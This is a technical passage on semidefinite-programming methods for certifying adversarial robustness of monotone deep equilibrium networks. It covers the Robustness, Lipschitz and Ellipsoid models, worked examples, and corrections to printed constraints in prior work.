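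That the semidefinite bound also beats the norm product is no accident: for a monDEQ it can never be worse. Let z0 be the equilibrium at x0, let r = z − Wz − Ux − u, and let r0 be the value of r at x0. At an equilibrium, every entry of z and r is non-negative and every product z_j·r_j is zero. Now take averages over the random vector behind any permitted moment matrix. The relaxed constraints imply that

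average of (z − z0)ᵀ(r − r0) ≤ 0

because zᵀr averages zero, z0ᵀr0 is zero, and the remaining terms −zᵀr0 and −z0ᵀr cannot be positive on average. Substituting r − r0 = (I − W)(z − z0) − U(x − x0) and applying monotonicity shows that the root-mean-square distance of z from z0 is at most ‖U‖/m times that of x from x0. The relaxation therefore contains the closed-form Lipschitz bound without anyone having to add it, and the Robustness Model certifies every input that this bound certifies.

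### The feedforward predecessor

The example is a looped version of one that Raghunathan and colleagues used to compare their semidefinite program with the triangle relaxation. Their units compute ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), without the factor 1/2. They also proved that the semidefinite program's advantage can grow with dimension. For one hidden layer of h units with random weights of +1 or −1, and d inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle bound on the sum of the hidden units is at least hd/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times h√d + d√h. If h = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows like √d.

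They tested the method on three MNIST networks at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The first had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained against PGD attacks. The semidefinite program failed to certify 18% of the test images, the linear program based on the triangle relaxation failed on all of them, and PGD attacks succeeded on 9%. The second network was trained to minimise the linear program's bound, and there the semidefinite program failed on 20% and the linear program on 22%. The gap was small because the triangle relaxation is exact for a unit that stays active or inactive throughout the ball, and on a typical input only 20% of that network's hidden units switched. In the third network, trained with a gradient penalty, 75% switched, and the linear program failed on 97% of the images while the semidefinite program failed on 20%.

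The Robustness Model takes the objective, the three ReLU conditions and the criterion from this work, but the contents of each ReLU equation change. In a feedforward network, a unit's input depends only on the previous layer, but in an implicit layer, the equation for unit j can involve the products of z_j with every hidden unit, and W no longer puts the units in an order.

Raghunathan and colleagues use interval arithmetic to bound every activation in advance, one layer after another, and add those bounds to the program as quadratic constraints. Without the bounds on the intermediate layers, their certificates left an error of more than 90%. An implicit layer has no such order, so the calculation has no earlier hidden layer to start from.

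### Constraints that tighten the bound

Chen and colleagues list no extra constraints for the Robustness Model, although their appendix adds some to the other two models. Several kinds could be added without changing the number of rows in the moment matrix, but finding them and handling the longer list of constraints would take extra work.

**Bounds on z.** If every equilibrium in the ball satisfies l_j ≤ z_j ≤ u_j, one can add the constraint (z_j − l_j)(u_j − z_j) ≥ 0 for each unit, but good values of l_j and u_j are hard to find. For an L2 ball, the closed-form Lipschitz bound places z_j within ‖U‖ε/m of its value at x0. The averaging argument shows that the relaxation already implies the resulting constraint, although raising a negative lower limit to zero may still help. Maximising and minimising every z_j with the semidefinite program itself would take 174 extra programs per input for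 87 hidden units. Even exact bounds may not help. In the example, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, which gives the constraint z_j² ≤ z_j, and the spurious solution already satisfies it, with averages of 0.427 and 0.604.

**Triangle cuts.** Let q_j again be the quantity that enters the ReLU of unit j. If it lies between l < 0 and u > 0 throughout the ball, the triangle relaxation supplies the linear inequality

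z_j ≤ u(q_j − l)/(u − l)

This cut tightens the semidefinite program where it is weakest, on units in isolation. For the single neuron with inputs from −2.5 to 0.5, it lowers the bound from 0.5625 to the exact value of 0.5. The cut again requires bounds, this time on q_j. If those bounds show that a unit stays inactive throughout the ball, one can delete the unit. If it stays active, one can replace its ReLU with a linear equation and eliminate z_j. Either change removes a row from the matrix. The cut has no effect in the two-unit example, because the spurious solution averages 0.604 for each z_j, below the 0.75 that the cut allows.

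**Products of constraints.** Since z and r are non-negative at every equilibrium, so is the product of any two of their entries. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, considered such products for feedforward networks and concluded that they only increase the computation time. But their proof covers only the product of r_j with itself, which is a square, so the PSD condition already makes it non-negative. With two different units the conclusion fails. In the example, r1r2 averages −0.207 in the spurious solution, so the constraint r1r2 ≥ 0 excludes it. To find the new bound, let S = 2(z1 + z2) and D = 2(z1 − z2). Combined with the ReLU equations, the new constraint gives

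S² ≤ 4x1² − 3D² + 8Dx2 − 4x2² ≤ 4x1² + (4/3)x2² ≤ 16/3

on average, and the bound on z1 + z2 drops from 1.207 to 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Because the loop in this example only rescales the units, the same constraint also helps in the feedforward setting of Ma and Sojoudi.

For 87 hidden units there are 3,741 pairs with four products each, which adds 14,964 constraints to the 1,045 in the original program for the L-infinity ball. A standard interior-point solver works with a dense matrix that has one row per constraint, and this matrix alone would take up about 2 gigabytes. It takes less computation to solve the original program first, add constraints only for the products that come out negative, and solve it again. The slope inequality from DeepSDP is weaker than these constraints. Given the ReLU equations, it reduces to z_i·r_j + z_j·r_i ≥ 0, where the left side is the sum of two of the four products.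 Adding it does not change the bound in the example.

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, explain why products are the right thing to add. Suppose z and r were non-negative in every outcome of the random vector behind the moment matrix, not only on average. Then z_j·r_j could average zero only if it were zero in every outcome, and each outcome would be a true network state. They prove that a convex program with this stronger requirement is exact for feedforward networks. Their argument does not depend on the order of the layers, so it should also apply to a monDEQ with an L-infinity ball. The requirement is intractable, but the natural approximation is to require that all the pairwise products be non-negative on average, which still gives a semidefinite program.

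**Splitting.** One can also divide the range of a variable and solve a program for each part. If x2 lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies x2² ≤ x2, which is stronger than x2² ≤ 1. In the example, splitting the square at x2 = 0 lowers the bound to about 1.10 but requires two programs instead of one. Repeated splitting multiplies the number of programs. Ma and Sojoudi avoid this by turning the alternatives into a single convex cut. In each round they look for directions in which the current solution is far from rank one, derive a cut for such a direction, and solve again. They report that the gap between the bound and the true maximum shrinks as cuts accumulate, but each round requires solving another semidefinite program.

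### When a bound is not negative

One cannot tell from the size of a non-negative bound whether the network is vulnerable or the relaxation is too loose. In the example, a bias difference of −1.1 gives a bound of 0.107, although the true maximum of the gap is −0.1, so the network is robust. With a difference of −0.9, the bound is 0.307 and the network is vulnerable.

The optimal matrix is more informative. Its first row contains a candidate input, which always lies in the ball, and computing the equilibrium there takes little computation. In the example, the candidate is (1, 0), where z1 + z2 = 1. With a bias difference of −0.9, the rival class scores 0.1 higher there, so the candidate is an adversarial example and the original input is not robust. With −1.1, the predicted class still scores higher, so the candidate doesn't show whether the input is robust. If the optimal matrix has rank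 one, the candidate attains the bound exactly, so whenever the bound is positive, the candidate is an adversarial example. This is why Zhang regards exact certificates as the most useful kind.

To see how close their uncertified images were to being misclassified, Raghunathan and colleagues measured the correct class's remaining lead over its closest rival after a PGD attack. The lead averaged 4.5 on certified images but only 1.2 on uncertified ones, many of which had a lead close to zero. They suspect that stronger attacks would cause some of these to be misclassified. If so, part of the difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack arises because the attack is too weak, not because the relaxation is too loose.

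If certification fails at one radius, it may still succeed at a smaller one. The bound never decreases as the ball grows, so one can find the largest certifiable radius by bisection, solving up to nine programs for each radius tried. In the example with a bias difference of −1.3, every bound on z1 + z2 is proportional to ε. The network is robust for all radii below 1.3, but the semidefinite program certifies only those below 1.077, the norm product those below 0.919, and the triangle relaxation those below 0.867.

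## Certifying many inputs with one Lipschitz constant

The Robustness Model needs up to nine new programs for every input and every radius. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change with the input, and it is computed once for all inputs. Certifying an input then takes one evaluation of the network and a comparison of two numbers. But the constant reflects the steepest part of the input region, so the certified radii are too small wherever the network is flatter.

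For a given norm and an input region S, the Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in S

Computing it exactly is hard, but any upper bound on L will do for a certificate.

### The margin criterion

Let τ be the margin at x0, meaning the score of the predicted class y minus the highest rival score. If x is within ε of x0, no score can change by more than εL. At worst the predicted class loses εL and a rival gains εL, so the prediction holds if

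2εL < τ

Chen and colleagues use this criterion for both norms, but the factor 2 is larger than necessary for the L2 norm. If one score changes by the full εL, the others cannot change at all. Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The gap for class i changes by (e_i − e_y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(x0)), which is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, √2 · εL. So √2εL < τ is enough, and the certified radius grows by 41% for the same L. In the L-infinity norm, two scores can both change by εL, so the factor 2 is necessary.

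One can also bound the Lipschitz constant of each score gap directly. With exact constants, this is never worse than using one constant for all the scores, but ten classes require 45 constants, one for each pair. *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, 2022) uses one constant per class and compares (L_i + L_y)ε with the gap. In the L2 norm, this can be worse than the √2 criterion. For two linear scores with perpendicular gradients of length L, L_i + L_y is 2L, while the √2 criterion uses √2L.

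### The closed-form bound

Earlier Lipschitz bounds for deep networks get weaker with every layer, which is a problem for a model that behaves like an infinitely deep network. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) showed that a monDEQ's Lipschitz constant can be bounded using the monotonicity parameter m instead of depth.

To derive their bound, compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz be the difference between their equilibria and Δq the difference between the vectors that enter the ReLU. The ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so Δz_j has the same sign as Δq_j (or is zero) and is no larger in size. Hence, for every unit,

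Δz_j(Δq_j − Δz_j) ≥ 0

Add this up over the units and substitute Δq = WΔz + UΔx:

Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx

By monotonicity, the left side is at least m‖Δz‖². The right side is at most ‖Δz‖‖U‖‖Δx‖. Dividing by m‖Δz‖ gives ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖, and because the scores change by CΔz,

L ≤ ‖C‖‖U‖/m

For the two-unit network of Müller and colleagues, ‖C‖ is √2, ‖U‖ is 0.1√2 and m is 0.5, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.4. The output z1 − z2 is the difference between the two classes, so the criterion needs no factor of 2 or √2. An L-infinity radius of 0.05 allows an L2 distance of at most 0.05√2 ≈ 0.0707, which changes the output by at most 0.0283. The margin at x0 is 0.0385, so the output stays above 0.0102 and the prediction holds throughout the ball. The true minimum output is 0.0154. Kleene iteration gave no certificate on this ball.

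Most of that difference comes from replacing the square with a disc that contains it, not from the bound itself. The network is steepest where both units are positive, and its slope there has length √26/13 ≈ 0.392, so the bound of 0.4 is only 2% too high. Measured directly in the L-infinity norm, the Lipschitz constant is 6/13 ≈ 0.462, but converting that bound gives 0.4√2 ≈ 0.566. For an MNIST image, the conversion factor is 28 instead of √2.

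### Giving each unit its own weight

The closed form describes the network by three numbers, each a worst case over directions, and the worst direction may differ for each number. Fazlyab and colleagues avoid this for feedforward networks with LipSDP, a semidefinite program that uses the full matrices. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, extended the condition to equilibrium networks, mainly to train networks that satisfy it.

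The derivation starts from the same inequality for each unit, but multiplies it by a positive weight λ_j before adding up. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is ΔzᵀΛ(Δq − Δz) ≥ 0. Now suppose that some number γ satisfies

γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖CΔz‖² ≥ 2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz + UΔx − Δz)

for all vectors Δx and Δz, including pairs that never occur in the network. For pairs that do occur, the right side is non-negative, so ‖CΔz‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖ and γ is a Lipschitz bound. To turn the condition into a matrix inequality, fix Δz and insert the least favourable Δx, which is UᵀΛΔz/γ. What remains is

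2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ⪰ 0

The last term is quadratic in Λ. To get a linear matrix inequality (LMI), rescale Λ by γ, write ρ for γ², and keep Δx as a separate block:

[[2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − CᵀC, ΛU], [UᵀΛ, ρI]] ⪰ 0

Minimising ρ over Λ is a semidefinite program. For the MNIST network of Chen and colleagues, it has 88 unknowns: the 87 weights in Λ, and ρ. The matrix has 871 rows, but the program depends on U only through UUᵀ. Replacing U with an 87 × 87 matrix R that satisfies RRᵀ = UUᵀ therefore reduces the matrix to 174 rows, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

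Equal weights give back the closed form. Put Λ = λI into the inequality with γ. The first three terms are at least 2λm times the identity, and the other two subtract at most (‖C‖² + λ²‖U‖²)/γ. The inequality therefore holds if

γ ≥ (‖C‖²/λ + λ‖U‖²)/(2m)

The right side is smallest at λ = ‖C‖/‖U‖, where it equals ‖C‖‖U‖/m. The bound from the best Λ is therefore never larger than the closed-form bound.

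On the two-unit network, unequal weights remove the remaining 2%. With Λ = γ·diag(20, 30), the left side of the inequality becomes

[[12γ − 1/γ, 1/γ − γ], [1/γ − γ, 12γ − 1/γ]]

This matrix is PSD as soon as γ² ≥ 2/13, so the bound is √(2/13) ≈ 0.3922, exactly the true constant.

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant can certify a smaller radius than the true one. At x0 = (1, 0), only the first unit is active, the output is 0.2, and the gradient has length 0.283. The prediction holds for every L2 radius below 0.707, but dividing 0.2 by the global constant gives only 0.51. A program solved separately for each input can account for the smaller gradient near that input.

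The closed form also depends on the arbitrary scale of each hidden unit, unlike the LMI bound, where a suitable change in Λ cancels any rescaling. The closed form does not apply to the earlier example W = [[0, 10], [0, 0]], which violates the monotonicity condition. With Λ = diag(1, α), however, the matrix 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ is positive definite for every α above 25, and Revay and colleagues prove that this alone guarantees a unique equilibrium and a finite Lipschitz bound.

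The DeepSDP inequalities from the Shor relaxation, which compare two different units, cannot validly be used to strengthen the LMI, although LipSDP originally allowed multipliers of this kind. Suppose one unit's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. Comparing the changes as if they came from a single function gives 1 · (0 − 1) = −1, but this product must be non-negative for the argument to hold. As Revay and colleagues explain, the units share the same ReLU, but the change in a unit's output also depends on where its input started. The DeepSDP inequalities remain valid in the Robustness Model because they compare the values of two units at the same input.

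The LMI above is for the L2 norm. For the L-infinity norm, one can bound a single gap by replacing C with C_i − C_y and ρI with a diagonal matrix D. The squared change of the gap is then at most ΔxᵀDΔx, which is at most ε² times the sum of D's entries. Minimising that sum gives a bound at least as tight as multiplying the L2 bound for the same gap by √p0, since D = ρI is allowed. But the pixels now have different weights, so the shortcut to 174 rows no longer works.

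### The Lipschitz Model

Chen and colleagues look for the largest derivative instead of comparing pairs of inputs. This approach works for both norms and can restrict the inputs to a region S. They had previously used it for feedforward networks in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020).

Let J be the Jacobian of the hidden state, the p × p0 matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. The Jacobian of the scores is then CJ. If S is convex, integrating CJ along the straight line between two inputs shows that L is at most the largest norm of CJ on S. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the proof uses Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the limits of nearby Jacobians and the weighted averages of those limits.

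The first ingredient is the slope s_j of each ReLU. It is 1 when q_j is positive, 0 when q_j is negative, and anything from 0 to 1 when q_j is zero. Three quadratic inequalities describe this exactly:

s_j(s_j − 1) ≤ 0, s_j·q_j ≥ 0, (s_j − 1)q_j ≥ 0

If q_j = 3, for example, the last inequality forces s_j to be at least 1 and the first forces it to be at most 1.

Differentiating the equilibrium equation gives an equation in which J, like z itself, stands on both sides:

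J = diag(s)(WJ + U)

Monotonicity ensures that I − diag(s)W is invertible for all slopes s between 0 and 1, so s determines J. But J has 87 × 784 = 68,208 entries, far too many unknowns for a semidefinite program.

The model never needs the whole matrix. The norm of CJ is the largest value of vᵀCJt over input directions t with ‖t‖ ≤ 1 and output weights v whose dual norm is at most 1. (The dual of the L2 norm is the L2 norm itself. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values.) For this it is enough to know the vector JᵀCᵀv. Chen and colleagues introduce two vectors of length p, which they call r and y. From here on, these letters no longer stand for the residual and the predicted class. The vectors satisfy

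r − Wᵀy = Cᵀv, y = diag(s)r

and then JᵀCᵀv = Uᵀy. So 174 unknowns replace 68,208. Backpropagation through an equilibrium layer uses the same idea, since it computes the gradient of one weighted sum of scores and never forms J.

The Lipschitz Model maximises tᵀUᵀy subject to these equations, the inequalities for s, the equilibrium conditions for z, and the requirement that x lie in S. The objective and constraints have degree at most two for the L2 and L-infinity norms, so the Shor relaxation applies directly. The feedforward version is harder to relax because the objective in Chen's formulation is a product with one factor for each of the k hidden layers and one for t, so its degree is k + 1.

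In the experiments, S is one large ball that contains all the test images and a margin of ε around them. A separate small ball around each image could give a smaller constant but would require solving a separate program for each image. Chen and colleagues recommend the Robustness Model in that case.

### Two printed steps that need correcting

The program as printed contains two mistakes. The checks below are original to this report, but readers can repeat them by hand.

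The first mistake is in the constraint on v. The dual norm of v is at most 1 if wᵀv ≤ 1 for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, but the printed program treats w as another variable to choose, so the inequality only has to hold for one such w. Setting w = 0 satisfies both conditions for every v. Doubling v then doubles r, y and the objective, so the printed maximum is infinite unless the network is constant on S. The correct condition can be written without w. For the L2 norm, it is vᵀv ≤ 1. For the L-infinity norm, one can solve one program per class with v = e_k, because the maximum over the L1 ball occurs at one of its corners and flipping the signs of v and t together changes nothing.

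The second mistake is in a constraint that Chen and colleagues add in the supplement to avoid numerical trouble and tighten the relaxation:

‖r‖ ≤ ‖C‖‖v‖

The supplement derives it by taking the norm of the inverse of I − Wᵀdiag(s) to be the smallest singular value of that matrix. The norm of the inverse is in fact the reciprocal of the smallest singular value, and monotonicity does not keep it below 1. Take

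W = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], C = (1, 0), s = (1, 0)

This is a monDEQ with m = 1. The slopes occur, for instance, at x = (1, 0) when U is the identity and u is zero. Solving the equations gives r = (1, 1)v. Its length is √2·|v|, which exceeds the constraint's limit of |v|. A large m does not prevent such violations. With W = [[−19, 40], [−40, −19]], m is 20, as in the MNIST network, and the same C and s give r = (0.05, 2)v.

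For y there is a valid bound, and it is stronger than the one in the supplement whenever m is above 1. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, y_j·r_j ≥ y_j² for every unit. Multiplying r − Wᵀy = Cᵀv by yᵀ therefore gives

m‖y‖² ≤ yᵀ(I − Wᵀ)y ≤ yᵀCᵀv

and hence ‖y‖ ≤ ‖Cᵀv‖/m. A valid bound on r follows from r = Cᵀv + Wᵀy, namely ‖r‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖/m)‖Cᵀv‖.

Adding the inequalities y_j(r_j − y_j) ≥ 0 themselves would also help. The supplement already multiplies the equation for r by each entry of y, and with these inequalities the argument above also applies to averages. The relaxation for the L2 norm could then never return a bound above ‖C‖‖U‖/m.

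The first mistake probably did not affect the published constants. The supplement's discussion of the bounds on r and y uses the correct dual-norm condition, and the reported values are finite, which they should not be if the solver had received the printed program. The invalid constraint on r is more worrying because it may exclude the true maximum, so the result could be too low to be an upper bound. The paper and its supplement do not show whether this happened for the MNIST network. Checking would require solving the program again with the corrected bounds.

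### Using the reported constants

For their MNIST network, Chen and colleagues report an L2 bound of 4.67 from the Lipschitz Model and 4.80 from the closed form. The corresponding L-infinity bounds are 108.84 and 824.14. Each semidefinite bound took about half an hour to compute. The paper compares the model only with the closed form, so it is unclear whether the LMI would give an L2 bound above or below 4.67.

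The semidefinite program lowers the L2 bound by less than 3%. It lowers the L-infinity bound by a factor of 7.6, but much of that gain is due to a weak baseline. The baseline of 824.14 is the product of ‖U‖/m, √784 = 28, and the L-infinity norm of C (its largest row sum of absolute values), which for this network is about six times its L2 norm. The closed form can be converted more tightly, because the largest change in any score is at most the L2 length of the whole change, and the L2 distance between two inputs is at most 28 times their L-infinity distance. This gives a bound of 28 · 4.80 ≈ 134, and the semidefinite program's bound is about 19% lower.

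Even that advantage disappears for certification, because the √2 criterion also applies to the L-infinity ball after the conversion to L2. The table gives the largest change in a score gap that each method allows per unit of radius, so smaller numbers are better.

| Constant and criterion | L2 ball | L-infinity ball |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form, factor 2 | 9.60 | 1,648 |
| Lipschitz Model, factor 2 | 9.34 | 218 |
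| Closed form for L2, factor √2 | 6.79 | 190 |

These figures are on the network's own input scale. Preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.3081, so a raw L-infinity radius of 0.01 becomes 0.0325. At that radius, the Lipschitz Model with the factor 2 requires a margin of 7.07, while the closed form with the factor √2 requires 6.17. Chen and colleagues certify 24 of 100 test images at this radius with the Lipschitz Model and none with the closed form as they apply it. With the factor √2, the closed form would certify at least the same 24.

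This also limits the damage that the constraint on r could have done, because every image that Chen and colleagues certified with the Lipschitz Model, in either norm, is also certified by the closed form, whose proof does not involve r.

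## Enclosing all reachable outputs in an ellipsoid

A Lipschitz constant allows the scores to move equally far in every direction, and the Robustness Model bounds one score gap at a time. The Ellipsoid Model of Chen and colleagues encloses every score vector that the network can produce on the ball around x0. One program finds the enclosing set, and one can then test all K − 1 rival classes against it. (From here on, y is again the predicted class, and q is still the vector that enters the ReLU.)

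A PSD matrix Q and a vector b describe an ellipsoid in the space of the K scores. It contains every ξ with

‖Qξ + b‖ ≤ 1

The ellipsoid {x : ‖Qx + b‖₂ ≤ 1}, with Q symmetric positive definite, has centre −Q⁻¹b, and its semi-axis lengths are the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of Q. For example, Q = diag(1/3, 1) and b = 0 give an ellipse that extends 3 units from its centre along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. The volume is proportional to 1/det Q, so the smallest ellipsoid has the largest det Q. The model maximises log det Q instead of det Q because the logarithm makes the objective concave and the problem convex.

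### Containment as an identity

The ellipsoid has to contain F(x) for every x in the ball. That is infinitely many conditions on Q and b, and a solver cannot impose them one at a time. The same kind of identity that proved a bound on a single neuron can cover them all:

1 − ‖Q(Cz + c) + b‖² = σ0 + Σ σ1_i g_i + Σ τ_j z_j(z_j − q_j) + Σ σ2_j(z_j − q_j) + Σ σ3_j z_j

Here the g_i are only the ball constraints, and the multipliers are the same kind as in the order-1 certificate for a score gap. The table shows how many multipliers there are for 784 pixels and 87 hidden units.

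| Multiplier | Condition it belongs to | Sign | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ1 | x lies in the ball | non-negative | 1 for L2, 784 for L-infinity |
| τ | z_j(z_j − q_j) = 0 | any | 87 |
| σ2 | z_j ≥ q_j | non-negative | 87 |
| σ3 | z_j ≥ 0 | non-negative | 87 |

As before, the right side cannot be negative at an equilibrium with x in the ball, so the scores lie inside the ellipsoid.

For a monDEQ, some ellipsoid always satisfies the identity, for the same reason that the Robustness Model always returns a finite bound. But if C has rank below K, the reachable scores lie in a flat set of zero volume, so log det Q can grow without limit, and one has to describe the scores with fewer coordinates.

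### Removing the products of unknowns

To turn the identity into a matrix condition, let v = (x, z, 1) and collect all the multiplier terms except σ0 in one expression vᵀNv. The matrix N is linear in the multipliers. The vector inside the norm is also linear in v:

Q(Cz + c) + b = Rv, with R = [0, QC, Qc + b]

Let E be the matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the bottom right corner, so that vᵀEv = 1. The identity holds for some sum of squares σ0 exactly when its Gram matrix is PSD:

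E − N − RᵀR ⪰ 0

This is not yet an LMI, because RᵀR contains products of unknowns such as CᵀQ²C and CᵀQb. A Schur complement removes them. The condition is equivalent to

[[I, R], [Rᵀ, E − N]] ⪰ 0

in which Q, b and all the multipliers appear only linearly. To see the equivalence, multiply the larger matrix from both sides by a vector (w, v), which gives ‖w‖² + 2wᵀRv + vᵀ(E − N)v. The smallest value over w occurs at w = −Rv and equals vᵀ(E − N − RᵀR)v. The earlier 2 × 2 example works the same way: [[1, t], [t, 4]] is linear in t, but it is PSD exactly when t² ≤ 4. The price is K extra rows, so the matrix grows from 872 rows to 882 for ten classes.

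Anyone who implements the model from the appendix of Chen and colleagues should know about a misprint. The main text gives the L2 constraint a multiplier σ1, but the printed Gram matrix leaves it out, which amounts to fixing it at 1. The result would still be sound, but it could be far too large. For a single unit z = ReLU(x) whose output is the score, the program could never return an interval shorter than 2, however small the radius. (The appendix also swaps the labels σ2 and σ3, which is harmless.)

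### DeepSDP and Reach-SDP

The construction follows earlier work on feedforward networks. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe the input set, the activation functions and the safe outputs by one quadratic inequality each. Their verifier, DeepSDP, adds the three matrices and requires that

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

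Here, Q is a matrix of multipliers for the activation functions, not the shape of an ellipsoid. The solver searches for P and Q, while S describes a given safe set. If suitable P and Q exist, all outputs lie in that set.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) applies this to neural networks that control a physical system. It makes S an unknown too and searches for the smallest ellipsoid that contains every state the system can reach in one step. The Ellipsoid Model has the same three parts, except that the middle one has a single equation with a full matrix W instead of a stack of layers. Given *Reach-SDP*, the model is new mainly in applying the method to monDEQs, though Chen and colleagues call it a "novel form of reachability analysis".

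### Slope restrictions between pairs of units

The multipliers in the table treat each ReLU separately. One can link pairs of units by adding the DeepSDP inequalities that could also tighten the Robustness Model. Chen and colleagues take them from *Reach-SDP* and call them slope restrictions. Fazlyab and colleagues expect them to help most in deep networks, where the inequalities link units in different layers.

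Slope restrictions can tighten the bounds from both models. In an extreme example, two units have identical weights, z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the only output is z1 − z2, which is always zero. Without slope restrictions, the Robustness Model bounds the output by 0.5, and the Ellipsoid Model returns the interval from −1 to 1. Both units have the same q, so the slope restriction for this pair is (z1 − z2)² ≤ 0. Adding it lowers the Robustness Model's bound to zero and lets the Ellipsoid Model's interval become arbitrarily small.

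The ellipsoid does worse here even though, in one dimension, it is just an interval, so a mismatch in shape can't be the cause. Its identity must hold for the average of (z1 − z2)² over a random vector with any permitted moment matrix. That average can be 1, although the average of z1 − z2 never exceeds 0.5.

Each of the 3,741 pairs gets its own non-negative multiplier λ_ij, which raises the number of multipliers from 262 to 4,003 for the L2 ball and from 1,045 to 4,786 for the L-infinity ball. Chen and colleagues present the restrictions as optional and do not report how much they shrink the ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues add a refinement for pairs of units that are both active or both inactive throughout the ball. The inequality between the two units becomes an equation, so λ_ij may have either sign. In an implicit layer, one would first need bounds on q to identify these pairs.

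### Testing the rival classes

Once the solver has returned Q and b, certification needs no further optimisation. Let a = e_i − e_y, so that aᵀξ is the score gap of class i. Every point of the ellipsoid has the form ξ = Q⁻¹(w − b) with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and its gap is

aᵀξ = (Q⁻¹a)ᵀw − aᵀQ⁻¹b

The largest value occurs when w has length 1 and points along Q⁻¹a:

δ_i = ‖Q⁻¹a‖ − aᵀQ⁻¹b

The second part, −aᵀQ⁻¹b, is the gap at the centre of the ellipsoid, and ‖Q⁻¹a‖ measures how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards the rival class. If δ_i < 0 for every i other than y, the network is ε-robust at x0. With ten classes, checking this takes nine calculations with a 10 × 10 matrix. The containment condition already includes the biases c, so no bias difference needs to be added afterwards.

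Chen and colleagues illustrate the test with the first MNIST test image, a 7, and the rival class 3. They plot the class 7 score horizontally and the class 3 score vertically. The ten-dimensional ellipsoid projects onto this plane as an ellipse. A dashed line marks where the two scores are equal, and class 7 scores higher below it. Since the gap depends only on these two scores, its maximum is the same on the ellipse as on the full ellipsoid, and δ_3 is negative exactly when the ellipse lies below the line.

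For the L2 ball with ε = 0.1, the ellipse lies entirely below the line. The same holds for the other eight rival classes, so the image is certified. For the L-infinity ball with the same ε, the line cuts through the ellipse and the certificate fails. PGD found inputs in this ball whose scores lie above the line, including an image that the network classifies as a 3, so the failure is not due to the relaxation, and any sound verifier would also fail.

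The plot also shows dots for the outputs of individual inputs in the ball. These are only a sample, so the space between the dots and the ellipse may or may not contain other outputs. An ellipse that crosses the line therefore does not prove that the network is vulnerable. The preprint stated the test as "if and only if", which the published version corrects to "if".

### Smallest volume and smallest gap

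Even with a perfect relaxation, minimising the ellipsoid's volume would not necessarily minimise its extent in the direction of a given score gap, which certification depends on. Volume depends on the product of the semi-axes, so doubling one and halving another leaves it unchanged but can change that extent considerably.

Consider a monDEQ with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, whose scores are the hidden units themselves:

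W = −I, U = diag(14, 2), u = (38, 20)

On the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around zero, both units stay active, and solving for the equilibrium gives

z1 = 19 + 7x1, z2 = 10 + x2

The network predicts the first class, and the largest gap z2 − z1 over the reachable scores is −9 + 1 + 7 = −1, so the network is robust. The reachable scores fill a rectangle with half-widths 7 and 1, and the smallest ellipse around it has semi-axes 7√2 and √2. The order-1 identity proves that this ellipse contains all the outputs, so the program finds it. But the largest gap on the ellipse is −9 + √(98 + 2) = 1, which is positive, so the certificate fails.

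An ellipse with the same centre and semi-axes √56 and √8 also contains the rectangle, by the same identity. Its area is 51% larger, but its largest gap is −9 + √(56 + 8) = −1, which is exact and would certify the input. The program instead returns the smaller ellipse, which does not certify it.

More classes can make this worse, because the volume also depends on directions unrelated to the predicted class. Suppose ten scores vary independently, each by up to s from its central value. The gap between two scores can then change by at most 2s. The smallest enclosing ellipsoid is a ball of radius s√10, which allows a change of s√20 ≈ 4.47s, more than twice as much.

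Enclosing the outputs in a polytope instead of an ellipsoid avoids the mismatch. Hu and colleagues use both shapes. For a polytope, they fix the direction of each face in advance and solve one program per face to find how far out it must lie. For a face in the direction e_i − e_y, the equivalent program for a monDEQ is the dual of the Robustness Model, with slope restrictions added. Hu and colleagues prefer ellipsoids in higher dimensions because good directions are hard to find there. Certification avoids this difficulty because the K − 1 relevant directions are already known. The Robustness Model is therefore the better choice when only a certificate is needed, and it also certified more images in the L-infinity experiments of Chen and colleagues.

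### What else the ellipsoid is good for

The formula for δ_i works for any vector a, so the same Q and b bound every linear combination of the scores. They give, for example, a lower bound on the predicted class's score over the ball, or upper and lower bounds on the average score. If the test fails for class 3 but succeeds for every other rival of class 7, the network can only predict 7 or 3 anywhere in the ball. Running the Robustness Model for all nine rivals would also show this, but each new combination of scores would require another semidefinite program.

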